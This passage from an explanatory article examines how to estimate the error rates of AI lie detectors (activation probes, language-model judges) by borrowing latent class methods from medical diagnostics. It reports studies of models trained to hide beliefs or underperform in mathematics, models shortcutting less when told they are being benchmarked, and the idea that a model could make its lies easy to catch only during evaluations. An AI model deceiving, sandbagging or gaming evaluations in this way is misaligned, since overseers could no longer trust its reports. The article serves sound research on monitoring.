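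The judges had error rates between 28% and 36%. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. Kohli converted the average into an effective number of votes, using a formula from survey sampling. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The share of judges who err varies from item to item as much as it would with about two independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this effective number of independent judges above 1/r, or 2.6, and the first five already bring it to 1.96.

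The majority verdict was correct on 72.0% of the items, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Kohli estimated how well independent judges would have done by simulating votes from each judge's own pattern of errors on easy, medium and hard items. The simulated panel was correct about 94% of the time. When the real panel was unanimous, which happened on 319 items, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% under independence. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if the judges' errors were independent.

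The judges also shared errors on items with the same true answer. Within each of the three human labels, the panel still had only 1.85 to 2.40 effective votes. Differences in item difficulty explained 6.8% of the gap between 72% and 94%. However, Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, which would miss items that are easy for people but mislead language models.

Kohli repeated the study on three other tasks and tried different ways of combining the votes:

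| | Main task | Same task, other sentences | Choosing an explanation | Choosing the better reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Votes weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted if independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

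The Dawid–Skene method and accuracy weighting closed at most 11% of the gap, even though the accuracy weights came from the correct answers. Weights based on the correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on the last task but did worse than a simple majority vote at choosing explanations.

None of these tasks involved detecting lies, and most of the judges date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models do not necessarily make more independent errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) cites earlier research in which errors became more correlated as models became more capable.

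The human majority is also an imperfect reference standard, particularly since a third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most. When the majority label is wrong, every judge that gives the right answer is marked wrong, which adds correlation to their measured errors. This probably explains only a small part of the result. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had just 2.67 effective votes. On the task of choosing the better reply, which had fixed correct answers, the average correlation was 0.44.

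### Measurements on probes

Gorbett and colleagues directly compared the errors of probes with those of text answers. They used 15 models from five families and five datasets of true and false claims. For each model, they trained probes on its activations and asked it whether each claim was true. They then counted how often two models' probes both labeled the same false claim as true, and how often two models' text answers did.

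For two detectors that accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, with a correlation of ρ between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is what independent errors would produce, and the second is the covariance. Gorbett and colleagues set the threshold for text answers so that they accepted as many claims as the probes did. With a simple probe based on the difference between average activations for true and false claims, the results were:

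| | Text answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| False claims both accept | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Expected from independent errors | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Added by correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |

The probes shared fewer errors because they made fewer, not because their errors were more independent. The difference between the error correlations for probes and text answers is within the margin of error. With logistic regression, another common type of probe, the correlation was 0.12 higher than for text answers, a statistically clear difference.

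The Dawid–Skene method underestimated error rates in some of these data. Two models cannot both accept false claims more often than the more accurate one accepts them. Yet for text answers about film reviews, in 51 of 78 pairs of models, both models accepted false claims more often than the method estimated that the better one did.

These measurements compare detectors of the same kind on different models. A team checking one AI system would need to know how often different kinds of detectors, such as a probe and a judge, are wrong about the same statements from that system. No published study appears to have measured this.

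### Modelling dependence among judges

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan) adds dependence between judges to the Dawid–Skene model. It uses an Ising model, which is the log-linear model from the previous section with an interaction for every pair of judges. With six judges, the model has 43 unknowns if the interactions differ between the two true classes and 28 if they are the same. When they are the same, the best verdict is still a weighted vote, but the weights account for redundant judges.

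Ignoring dependence between judges can cause large errors, as an invented example shows. Three judges vote no, yes and yes, and the two possible answers are equally likely before the votes. A method that uses each judge's exact error rates but assumes independence gives yes a probability of 97%, when the correct figure is 4%. The second and third judges rarely vote yes together, and this pattern of votes occurs 0.5% of the time when the answer is no but only 0.02% of the time when it is yes. The dependence in this example is extreme, but ignoring it is the only source of the error.

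The method also did better on real data. Six language models judged whether passages answered a question, whether comments were toxic and whether summaries were accurate. The table shows the share of items that each method labeled correctly:

| | Passages | Comments | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 80% | 69% | 60% |
| Weighted vote assuming independence | 82% | 72% | 61% |
| Ising, same interactions in both classes | 88% | 77% | 64% |
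| Ising, different interactions | 90% | 79% | 68% |

These gains are larger than any method achieved consistently in Kohli's study, though the tasks and judges were different. The model assumes that interactions between pairs of judges fully describe the dependence, and that these interactions are the same for every item in a class. It can only approximate a shared cause of error, such as difficult items, and the approximation is good only if the effect is weak. Balasubramanian and colleagues fitted the model with an approximate version of EM, which they have not yet proved converges to the right answer. They also tuned its settings by hand for the best performance, which a team without labels might be unable to do.

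The experiments measured whether the combined verdicts were correct, but evaluating detectors also requires accurate estimates of individual judges' error rates, which the experiments did not check. As with models A and B in the previous section, two patterns of dependence can fit the same votes perfectly and imply different error rates.

### When lies are rare

Even a very small correlation can distort the estimates if few statements are lies. Suppose that 1% of an AI system's statements are lies and that its detectors all have 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Each detector has a J of 0.6 (0.8 + 0.8 − 1). If the detectors err independently on lies but have a correlation of r between their false alarms, the covariance of any two is:

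p(1 − p) × J² + (1 − p) × r × F(1 − F)

Here p is the share of lies and F is the false positive rate. The first term, which comes from the lies, is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.36 = 0.0036. The second, which comes from the shared false alarms, is 0.99 × 0.16 × r. The two are equal when:

r = p × J² / (F(1 − F)) = 0.01 × 0.36 / 0.16 = 0.0225

A correlation of about 0.02 between the detectors' errors thus adds as much covariance as all the lies do. Out of 100,000 statements, 99,000 are honest. Two detectors would both flag 3,960 of these if their errors were independent, and about 4,316 if their errors had a correlation of 0.0225. The difference is less than 0.4% of the honest statements.

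A latent class model that assumes independence attributes all of the covariance to lies. To see the effect, suppose that 5% of the honest statements are fiction and that three detectors flag fiction more often than other honest statements. Their overall specificity remains 80%, and their errors are independent within each of the three groups (lies, fiction and everything else). Applying the three-test formulas gives these estimates:

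| Share of fiction each detector flags | Correlation between false alarms | Estimated share of lies | Estimated sensitivity | Estimated specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 1.0% | 80% | 80% |
| 46% | 0.02 | 3.8% | 63% | 81% |
| 95% | 0.19 | 5.9% | 93% | 84% |

The first row gives the correct values. In the second, the model finds a class that mixes lies with fiction, so it overestimates the share of lies nearly fourfold and underestimates the sensitivity. In the third, the class is about the size of the lies and the fiction combined, and five-sixths of those statements are fiction, so the estimated sensitivity of 93% mostly measures how well the detectors find fiction. With only three detectors, the model fits the data exactly in every row, so the investigator would have no warning that the second and third rows are wrong.

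The correlation in the last row is lower than the 0.28 that Gorbett and colleagues found between probes. Their probes judged claims and did not look for lies, so that figure may not apply here, but the correlation would have to be more than ten times smaller to reach 0.02.

### Designs that could reduce dependence

Using models from different families reduces error correlation a little. In the study by Gorbett and colleagues, the average error correlation between simple probes was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the difference was no longer statistically clear when they compared only models of similar size. In Kohli's panel, judges from the same family had error correlations only about 0.05 higher than judges from different families, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each family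 reduced the effective number of votes to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

When Gorbett and colleagues trained each probe on separate examples, the error correlation fell by 0.04 for logistic regression probes and did not fall for the simpler ones. Separate examples do not help if they all contain the same misleading pattern, as the test with square brackets showed.

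Removing the pattern from the training data may be more effective. von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe partly on questions where the instructions told the model to answer incorrectly, so that answering truthfully meant disobeying. The new probe had an AUC of 1.00 on the brackets test. They also tested it on answers from models playing characters such as a flat-earther, with true and false answers placed after the same instructions. Its AUC there was 0.976, compared with 0.901 for the best earlier probe.

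The training data was designed to break this pattern, so the improvement on role-play is more informative than the perfect score. Other misleading patterns probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, one earlier probe passed the brackets test and two similar tests almost perfectly, but its AUC on role-play was only 0.17. Detectors trained on the same improved data could still share any remaining errors.

Combining different kinds of detector seems promising, since a judge that sees only text cannot pick up a quirk of the activations, but the available evidence is indirect. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) combined several scores for detecting false statements that a model presents as fact. Some used only the model's text, and others used the probabilities it gave to each word. The combination beat the best single score in 18 of 20 settings. However, combining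 only the text-based scores beat the best single text-based score in 19 of 20, so the benefit may not have come from mixing the two kinds. The paper also trained the combinations on labeled answers and measured their accuracy, not the correlation between the individual scores' errors.

Finally, researchers can make lies more common in the test set, for example by instructing the model to lie in half of the conversations. This reduces the influence of dependent errors on the estimates, but does not make the errors independent. If 10% of statements were lies, shared false alarms would need a correlation of 0.225 to produce as much covariance between the same 80% detectors as the lies do. If half were lies, even a correlation of 1 would not be enough. However, the resulting error rates would describe instructed lies, and a detector may perform differently on lies that a model tells without instruction.

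## Does a test keep its error rates in a new population?

Instructing a model to lie in half of its test conversations provides plenty of true cases, just as adding a tuberculosis sanatorium does for a study of schoolchildren. Hui and Walter's two-population method needs the proportion of true cases to differ between the populations. It also requires each test to have the same sensitivity and specificity in both. If even one test's sensitivity could differ, there would be seven unknowns, and the data can determine only six.

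### Spectrum effects

A test's sensitivity is an average over the ill people in a study, so it depends on who they are. Suppose a test detects 95% of severe cases and 55% of mild ones. In a hospital where seven out of eight ill people have severe disease, its sensitivity is 90%. In a screening program where only one in eight does, its sensitivity is 60%. Such differences are called spectrum effects.

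Specificity varies for similar reasons. An antibody test that stays positive after a cure will produce more false positives in a region where many people have had the infection. The accuracy of cervical smears can depend on a woman's age, whether she carries human papillomavirus, and whether she came for screening or because of a problem.

This is a problem for the two-population method. The method works best when prevalence differs greatly between the populations, but whatever makes a disease common in one population often makes it more severe there too. People entered the Missouri sanatorium because tuberculosis had made them ill, while an infected schoolchild might have had no symptoms. Only about 15 of the roughly 960 infected people in Hui and Walter's data were in the school district, so the estimated sensitivities mostly describe sanatorium patients, as does the check against culture-proven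 cases. If the skin tests had missed a third of the infected children, they would have missed five children out of 555, too few to affect the estimates much.

### What the model estimates when sensitivity varies

Toft, Jørgensen and Højsgaard (2005), in *Diagnosing diagnostic tests*, simulated studies in which a test's sensitivity differed between the two populations. The estimated sensitivity was biased towards the sensitivity in the population with the higher prevalence, which supplies most of the ill people. Branscum, Johnson and colleagues (2009), in *On the Interpretation of Test Sensitivity in the Two-Test Two-Population Problem*, later found that this pattern depends on one of the tests being perfectly specific. Otherwise, the estimate can lie outside the range between the two true sensitivities.

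An invented example shows both cases. Investigators give two tests to 1,000 people in a screening program, of whom 100 are ill, and to 1,000 hospital patients, of whom 500 are ill. Test 1, described above, has a sensitivity of 60% in the screening program and 90% in the hospital, and a specificity of 90% in both. Test 2 detects 80% of ill people whether their disease is mild or severe.

First, suppose that test 2 never gives a false positive and the investigators know this. Then the 80 people in the screening program and the 400 in the hospital who are positive on test 2 are all ill. Test 1 is positive for 48 of the 80 (60%) and 360 of the 400 (90%). A model that assumes test 1 has the same sensitivity in both populations combines the two groups and estimates that sensitivity at 408/480, or 85%. This is wrong for both populations, but closer to the hospital's figure. An investigator who looked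 at the two groups separately would notice the problem.

Now suppose that test 2 has a specificity of 90%. With unlimited data, Hui and Walter's method gives these estimates:

| | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence in screening program | 10% | 6% |
| Prevalence in hospital | 50% | 48% |
| Sensitivity of test 1 | 60% and 90% | 94% |
| Specificity of test 1 | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity of test 2 | 80% | 80% |
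| Specificity of test 2 | 90% | 87% |

The estimated sensitivity of test 1 is higher than its true value in either population. Because the model holds that sensitivity constant, it counts about 40 of the 100 ill people in the screening program as healthy, along with about 22 of the 500 in the hospital. This hides most of test 1's misses and makes test 2's correct positives look like false positives, as with the 91 hard cases in the example of shared errors. The estimates again fit the data exactly.

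If test 1 instead had a sensitivity of 90% in the screening program and 60% in the hospital, the estimate would be 56%, below both. The only solution Branscum and colleagues knew of for this situation was to use prior information about at least two of the unknowns.

Using three tests in a single population avoids the assumption that error rates are the same across populations. But the results apply only to that population, and anyone who uses them elsewhere makes that assumption again.

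### From instructed lies to trained ones

A team evaluating truth detectors could use the two-population method by running two detectors on ordinary conversations, where lies are presumably rare, and on conversations where the model has instructions to lie. The team would have to assume that each detector catches the same share of instructed lies as of lies in ordinary conversations. More commonly, a team measures a detector only on instructed lies and hopes the result holds for other lies.

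The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tested this kind of transfer in June 2026. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compared four detectors:

- **The Apollo probe** scores the model's activations while it gives its answer. The researchers trained it on true and false facts, paired with instructions to be honest or deceptive.
- **The Did-You-Lie probe**, a new method, asks the model whether it just lied and scores the activations at its yes-or-no reply.
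- **The unrelated-questions classifier** asks 50 fixed yes-or-no questions after the statement and uses the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no".
- **The judge**, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the model's reasoning and answer, and grades its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10. A grade of 8 or more counts as a lie.

The first three have adjustable thresholds, which the researchers set so that each detector flagged 1% of a collection of ordinary replies.

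They first tested instructed lies in 31 open-weight models (models anyone can download), ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The models answered trivia questions under 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that used pressure, role-play or direct instruction to encourage lying. They counted only questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, which they took as evidence that it knew the truth.

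For the second test, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide a belief. One type assumes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately does badly at mathematics in English and denies it. They also surveyed seven existing families of such models and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. A model trained to give a false answer may have come to believe it, or may produce it automatically.

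To avoid this problem, they kept only training examples in which the hidden belief was visible in the model's reasoning. They also tested some of the models on unfamiliar tasks that required the belief. The gender models, for example, had to translate sentences into French, where the form of a word can depend on the speaker's gender. Versions built on Qwen 3.5 27B behaved as intended in 60% of such cases, and those built on Qwen 3.6 27B in 78%. The mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of unfamiliar problems.

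The table gives the median results for the three detectors that do not read the reasoning. The figures for instructed lies come from the same base models before the extra training.

| | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained models | AUC, instructed lies | AUC, trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
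| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so 0.50 is no better than chance. The judge did much better, scoring 0.82 on the trained models. But this is partly because the researchers had verified the hidden beliefs from the same reasoning text that the judge reads. They would have excluded a model that hid a belief without writing about it.

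The Apollo probe still had an AUC of 0.75 on the trained models, so it tended to give lies higher scores than honest statements, even though its classifications were close to chance. Part of its failure therefore came from the threshold, which suited ordinary replies but not those of the trained models. Finding a better threshold would require labeled examples of the new kind of lie.

The tests differed in both what the lies were about and how the models came to tell them. To separate these two effects, the researchers gave an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B written instructions to act like the gender models. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still had balanced accuracies of only 0.50 and 0.51, so they failed on this kind of lie whether or not a model had been trained to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that its drop on the gender models came from the training.

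Results from the trained models may not apply to the lies that matter most. All 13 models come from two closely related base models, and they learned their behavior from edited transcripts of a model following instructions. Lies could be easier or harder to detect in a model that learned to lie at another stage of training.

### From one AI model to another

Detectors also performed differently on different models that received the same instructions to lie. These are some of the balanced accuracies that Cooney and colleagues report:

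| Model being tested | Apollo probe | Did-You-Lie probe | Unrelated questions | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.85 |

The Apollo probe is far better than the Did-You-Lie probe on Gemma but worse on the larger Qwen model, even though the researchers trained both probes afresh for each model. The judge is nearly perfect on two of the models and close to chance on Llama, which does not write out its reasoning before it answers. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The trend is encouraging, but it covers only instructed lies and is too weak to predict a detector's accuracy on any particular model.

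A false positive rate may not carry over either. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the original Apollo probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the published code. The probe scores a reply by averaging over its tokens (words and word fragments), so the threshold should have been the score that 1% of ordinary replies exceed. The code instead used the score that 1% of individual tokens exceed. With the corrected threshold, the share of deceptive responses caught on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. The original threshold must therefore have been too low and flagged more than 1% of ordinary replies.

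Even the corrected 1% applies only to the ordinary replies used to set the threshold. The rate could be much higher for other kinds of text, such as fiction.

### Probes on unfamiliar kinds of lie

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (November 2026) tested how well probes transfer between kinds of lie. They trained probes on four language models instructed to lie about whether statements were true, then applied the probes, without retraining, to other kinds of lie. In one, a model denies knowing the answer to a question from a user who has stated a harmful purpose. In another, it deliberately picks the wrong answer to such a question. In a third, it misdescribes itself.

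With the most training data and full access to activations, the average AUC was 0.99 on the original kind of lie and 0.67 on the others. On Llama 3.3 70B, AUC fell least (by 0.18) when the model misdescribed itself, a case where the instructions can also tell it to lie. It fell most (by 0.49) on deliberately wrong answers, where the probe did no better than chance.

Labeling errors could partly explain the probe's AUC of 0.49. Cooney and colleagues used another model to check the labels for Llama's deliberately wrong answers, and its labels differed for 34% of those marked as lies and 13% of those marked as honest. If the second model's labels were all correct, even a perfect detector would have an AUC of only about 0.77 on these data. But random labeling errors pull an AUC towards 0.5 but not past it, so a detector that worked well would still score clearly above 0.5.

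More training data often made transfer worse. Among probes with access to activations, it lowered the AUC on unfamiliar lies by about 0.02 on average, while the AUC on the original kind kept rising. Goyal and colleagues suggest the probes were learning details specific to the lies they were trained on, possibly including traces of the instruction to lie. A team that tested its probe only on the original kind of lie would see steady improvement and miss the decline on other kinds.

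### Judges whose errors depend on the transcript

A judge's error rates can differ between two AI systems even if it has no idea which system it is grading. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, studied judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task. The judge reads the agent's trajectory, the record of its actions and their results. Researchers often measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity once, on trajectories that people have labeled, and use them to correct the success rate of every agent:

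corrected rate = (share judged successful + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge's sensitivity and specificity were s and t on the labeled trajectories but are s′ and t′ on a particular agent's, and the agent's true success rate is θ, the corrected rate will be wrong by:

(θ × (s′ − s) + (1 − θ) × (t − t′)) / (s + t − 1)

Suppose the judge had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% on the labeled trajectories. One agent succeeds on half of its tasks but produces long trajectories, on which the judge recognizes only 40% of successes. The judge passes 25% of its attempts, and the correction turns this into 21%. A second agent succeeds on 40% of its tasks and produces trajectories like the labeled ones, so its corrected rate is the true 40%. The worse agent therefore appears to succeed almost twice as often as the better one. The same error would distort a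 comparison of how often two AI systems lie if one system's lies were in longer conversations and the detector missed more of them.

The drop in the example is not extreme. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of three judges grading agents that use the web. The judges recognized 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of trajectories, but only 18% to 48% in the longest. The longer trajectories may differ in other ways, so length may not be the cause.

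In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, the standard correction was wrong by as much as 24.5 percentage points for one agent, even though it used the judge's exact average error rates. It never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 attempts.

Asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict can make it less accurate on some trajectories, because repetition strengthens whichever answer the judge usually gives, even if it is wrong. If a judge recognizes 88% of successes in short trajectories and 36% in long ones, a majority of three independent verdicts would recognize 96% and 30%, respectively.

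Evaluators could instead estimate separate error rates for each kind of trajectory, just as a doctor might use different sensitivities for mild and severe disease. This requires many more labels. Ameur and colleagues divided trajectories into 48 kinds by length, type of task and use of tools. With 600 labels, only 21% of the trajectories they wanted to evaluate belonged to a kind with at least five labeled successes and five labeled failures, compared with 80% with 4,800 labels. With three judges, the three-test formulas could give the error rates for each kind without any labels, but only if the judges' errors were independent within each kind.

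### Subjects that react to being tested

A medical test usually has the same error rates in a study as in a clinic with similar patients, because what it detects, such as bacteria, does not change when someone tests for it. Tests for faked symptoms are an exception. Psychologists often evaluate these tests on healthy volunteers whom they have asked to pretend. Someone seeking compensation for a memory problem has more at stake than a volunteer and may have read about how the tests work.

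AI models may also react to being tested, and they increasingly seem to suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes its tests of unreleased models. In 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

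A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily behave differently. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behavior in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, the opposite of what one would expect if they behaved better when they suspected a test. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose shifted its performance substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

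A newer model may be more sensitive to being told that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, which its author calls very tentative, that added one line to a task saying it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut in 7% of attempts, down from 34%. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Larger studies of the effect are scarce. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic found signs of such awareness influencing a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, but offered little estimate of how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction.

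Whether a truth detector's sensitivity is the same in a test as in ordinary use depends on how the model's behavior changes when it suspects a test. If the model lies less often but tells the same kinds of lies, only the prevalence changes. The sensitivity stays the same, although the test will underestimate how often the model lies in ordinary use. If the model tells different kinds of lies, the sensitivity changes too. Suppose a detector catches 90% of careless lies and 40% of careful ones. If a model in ordinary use tells 50 of each, the detector's sensitivity is 65%. If the model still tells 50 careless lies during a test but only 10 careful ones, the measured sensitivity is 82%.

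Cooney and colleagues say a capable model could do this deliberately, by making its lies easy to detect during evaluations and saving subtler ones for later. They know of no study that has tested whether this happens with lie detectors. They suggest training models against this behavior, since researchers can easily measure whether a lie gets past a detector. But that training might also make it harder to verify what the models believe, and researchers need to verify this to know which statements are lies.

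## Is the class that the model finds the condition we care about?

Investigators who fit a two-class model call one class ill and the other healthy. But the classes may not match the condition they want to detect, even if the tests err independently within each class and the study is very large.

Court verdicts show the difference. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) discusses an analysis of 411 American burglary and car theft trials from the 1950s. The data included each jury's verdict and the judge's own opinion of the case. The analysis used Hui and Walter's method, with the two crimes as the two populations, and estimated that juries acquitted 19% of guilty defendants and convicted about 1% of innocent ones.

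"Guilty" could mean that the defendant committed the crime, or that the evidence proved it. If a burglar leaves little evidence, the judge and jury will probably both favour acquittal, and the model will group the burglar with innocent people. The 19% may therefore describe how often juries acquit when the case is strong, and the share of burglars who go free could be much higher.

### Why the estimated error rates tend to be too low

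Uebersax showed in 1988 that, under two conditions, a mismatch between the latent class and the true condition makes tests look more accurate than they are. The conditions are:

- among people in the same latent class, true status has no further effect on the test results;
- each test is positive at least as often in the class called ill as in the class called healthy.

The proof, which Spencer sets out, is short. Let Se and F be a test's sensitivity and false positive rate for the latent class, with J = Se − F as before. Let m be the share of truly healthy people who belong to the model's ill class. The test is positive for a proportion Se of these people and for a proportion F of the other healthy people, because true status makes no difference within a class. The true false positive rate is therefore:

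(1 − m) × F + m × Se = F + m × J

Since J is not negative, this is at least as high as F, the rate that the model estimates. In the same way, if k is the share of truly ill people who belong to the model's healthy class:

true share of cases missed = estimated share missed + k × J

Subtracting both true error rates from 1 gives the test's true J, which is (1 − m − k) times the estimated J. This factor is the same for every test, so if m + k is less than 1, a test that is better at detecting the latent class is also better at detecting the true condition. But the model understates both error rates most for the tests that look best, those with the highest estimated J.

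Estimated error rates can also be too high, because the first condition can fail. In the earlier example of three equally good tests, the class that the model found mostly reflected the two tests that shared errors. The third test depended directly on the true condition, so the model overestimated its error rate.

The result also applies to error rates, not numbers of errors, which also depend on the size of each class. The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. To check whether a court meets that standard, we need the ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions. Spencer points out that even if both estimated error rates are too low, the estimated ratio could be too high or too low.

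Spencer extended the result to models in which error rates vary with other information, such as the strength of the evidence. In a later set of 271 trials, such a model estimated that juries convicted 25% of the defendants in its not-guilty class, and that judges would have convicted 37%. If versions of the two conditions hold, the true rate for juries is unlikely to be much below 25% under any definition of guilt. The rate for judges could be as low as 19%. The trials were not a random sample, so these figures don't describe American courts in general. Still, the example shows that a latent class model can sometimes give a useful lower limit on error even when nobody has settled what the true class is.

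### Three hearing tests

Pepe and Janes fitted a latent class model to the results of three tests for hearing impairment on 666 subjects, then compared it with a gold standard that the model had not used.

| | False positive rate, model | False positive rate, true | Cases missed, model | Cases missed, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 12.9% | 40.1% | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Test 2 | 13.3% | 36.0% | 23.8% | 37.5% |
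| Test 3 | 31.2% | 53.7% | 10.2% | 24.9% |

All six estimates are too low, some by a factor of three. The model also estimated the prevalence at 54%, but only 42% of the subjects had impaired hearing.

The model's conclusions about individuals were far too confident. It gave the 207 subjects who were positive on all three tests a 99% probability of impairment, but only 63% of them were impaired. It gave the 162 who were negative on all three a 1% probability, but 23% of them were impaired.

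Pepe and Janes attribute the bias to conditional dependence, and data from the gold standard show that the tests were strongly dependent among people with the same true status. The formulas above describe much the same problem differently. If people with normal hearing belong to two different latent classes, their results on the three tests will be correlated.

Each test in the table gives its own estimate of the mismatch, so we can check how well this description fits. For test 1, m is (40.1 − 12.9) / 71.2, or 38%. The other two tests give 36% and 38%. The corresponding values of k are 25%, 22% and 25%. We would not expect the three tests to agree so closely if the model's class had nothing to do with the bias. They seem to respond mostly to some shared feature that overlaps with hearing impairment but is not the same thing. We can't tell from the data what that feature is.

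The description is only approximate. Of the 75 subjects who were positive on tests 1 and 3 but negative on test 2, 37% had impaired hearing, but we would expect about 54% from the mismatch alone.

### Graduates who do not report their failing grades

The cause of the mismatch is easier to see in a survey. Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau (2008), in *Good item or bad—can latent class analysis tell?*, asked University of Maryland graduates three questions about low grades and compared the answers with the registrar's records. One question asked whether they had ever received a D or an F, the university's two lowest grades. Another asked for their worst grade. The third asked about "an unsatisfactory or failing grade", which the researchers had deliberately worded vaguely.

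For the 954 graduates who answered all three, the latent class model and the records gave these error rates:

| Question | Cases missed, model | Cases missed, records | False positive rate, model | False positive rate, records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any D or F | 2.1% | 26.2% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| Unsatisfactory or failing grade | 45.1% | 59.0% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| Worst grade | 1.2% | 25.0% | 3.2% | 2.9% |

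The model's estimates of the false positive rates were about right, but it missed most of the underreporting. For the two clear questions, it estimated that 1% or 2% of people with a low grade failed to report it, but the true share was a quarter.

Solving for k gives 25%, 26% and 25%. We would expect these results if about 145 of the 573 graduates with a D or F answered all three questions as though they had never received one. Kreuter and colleagues think people were giving the more socially acceptable answer.

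The model cannot detect this kind of error because it identifies errors only when a person's answers disagree. Someone who reports a D in answer to one question and denies it in answer to another must have made a mistake, but someone who denies it every time gives exactly the same answers as a graduate with good grades. Moving those 145 people from one class to the other would not change any of the counts the model is fitted to, so neither a larger survey nor a better test of fit would reveal them.

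Kreuter and colleagues say that the model estimated the share of graduates with a D or F at about 55%, closer to the true 60% than the answers to any single question. Their other figures imply an estimate of 45%. The direct question had 45.5% positive answers, so the estimated prevalence must be (45.5 − 2.5) / (97.9 − 2.5), or 45%, and the other two questions give the same result. The 55% appears to be the size of the other class. If so, the model did no better than counting the positive answers to the direct question.

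The model did correctly identify the vague question as the worst of the three. The formulas predict this, since the mismatch reduces every question's J by the same factor. Kreuter and colleagues conclude that latent class models can find flawed questions but that researchers should not take the estimated error rates literally.

A second population did not reveal the hidden cases either. Kreuter and colleagues also applied Hui and Walter's method to pairs of questions, with men and women as the populations. According to the records, 68% of the men and 52% of the women had received a D or F. They estimated that the direct question missed 1.7% or 2.6% of cases, depending on the question it was paired with.

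Even the ranking failed when the populations were groups that had answered in different ways, either to a telephone interviewer, to an automated telephone system or on a website. The researchers had assigned people to the groups at random, so prevalence was nearly the same in all three, but people were more willing to report low grades online. In one pairing, the model estimated that the vague question missed no cases.

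### A hidden third state

A class can also fail to match the condition because there are more than two kinds of people. *On the robustness of latent class models for diagnostic testing* (Schofield, Maze and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when investigators fit a two-state model to a population that has additional states. Its example is rapid tests in Tanzania for leptospirosis, a bacterial infection that people catch from animals. The usual checks of fit cannot routinely detect the additional states, but leaving them out of the model causes substantial bias in the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence.

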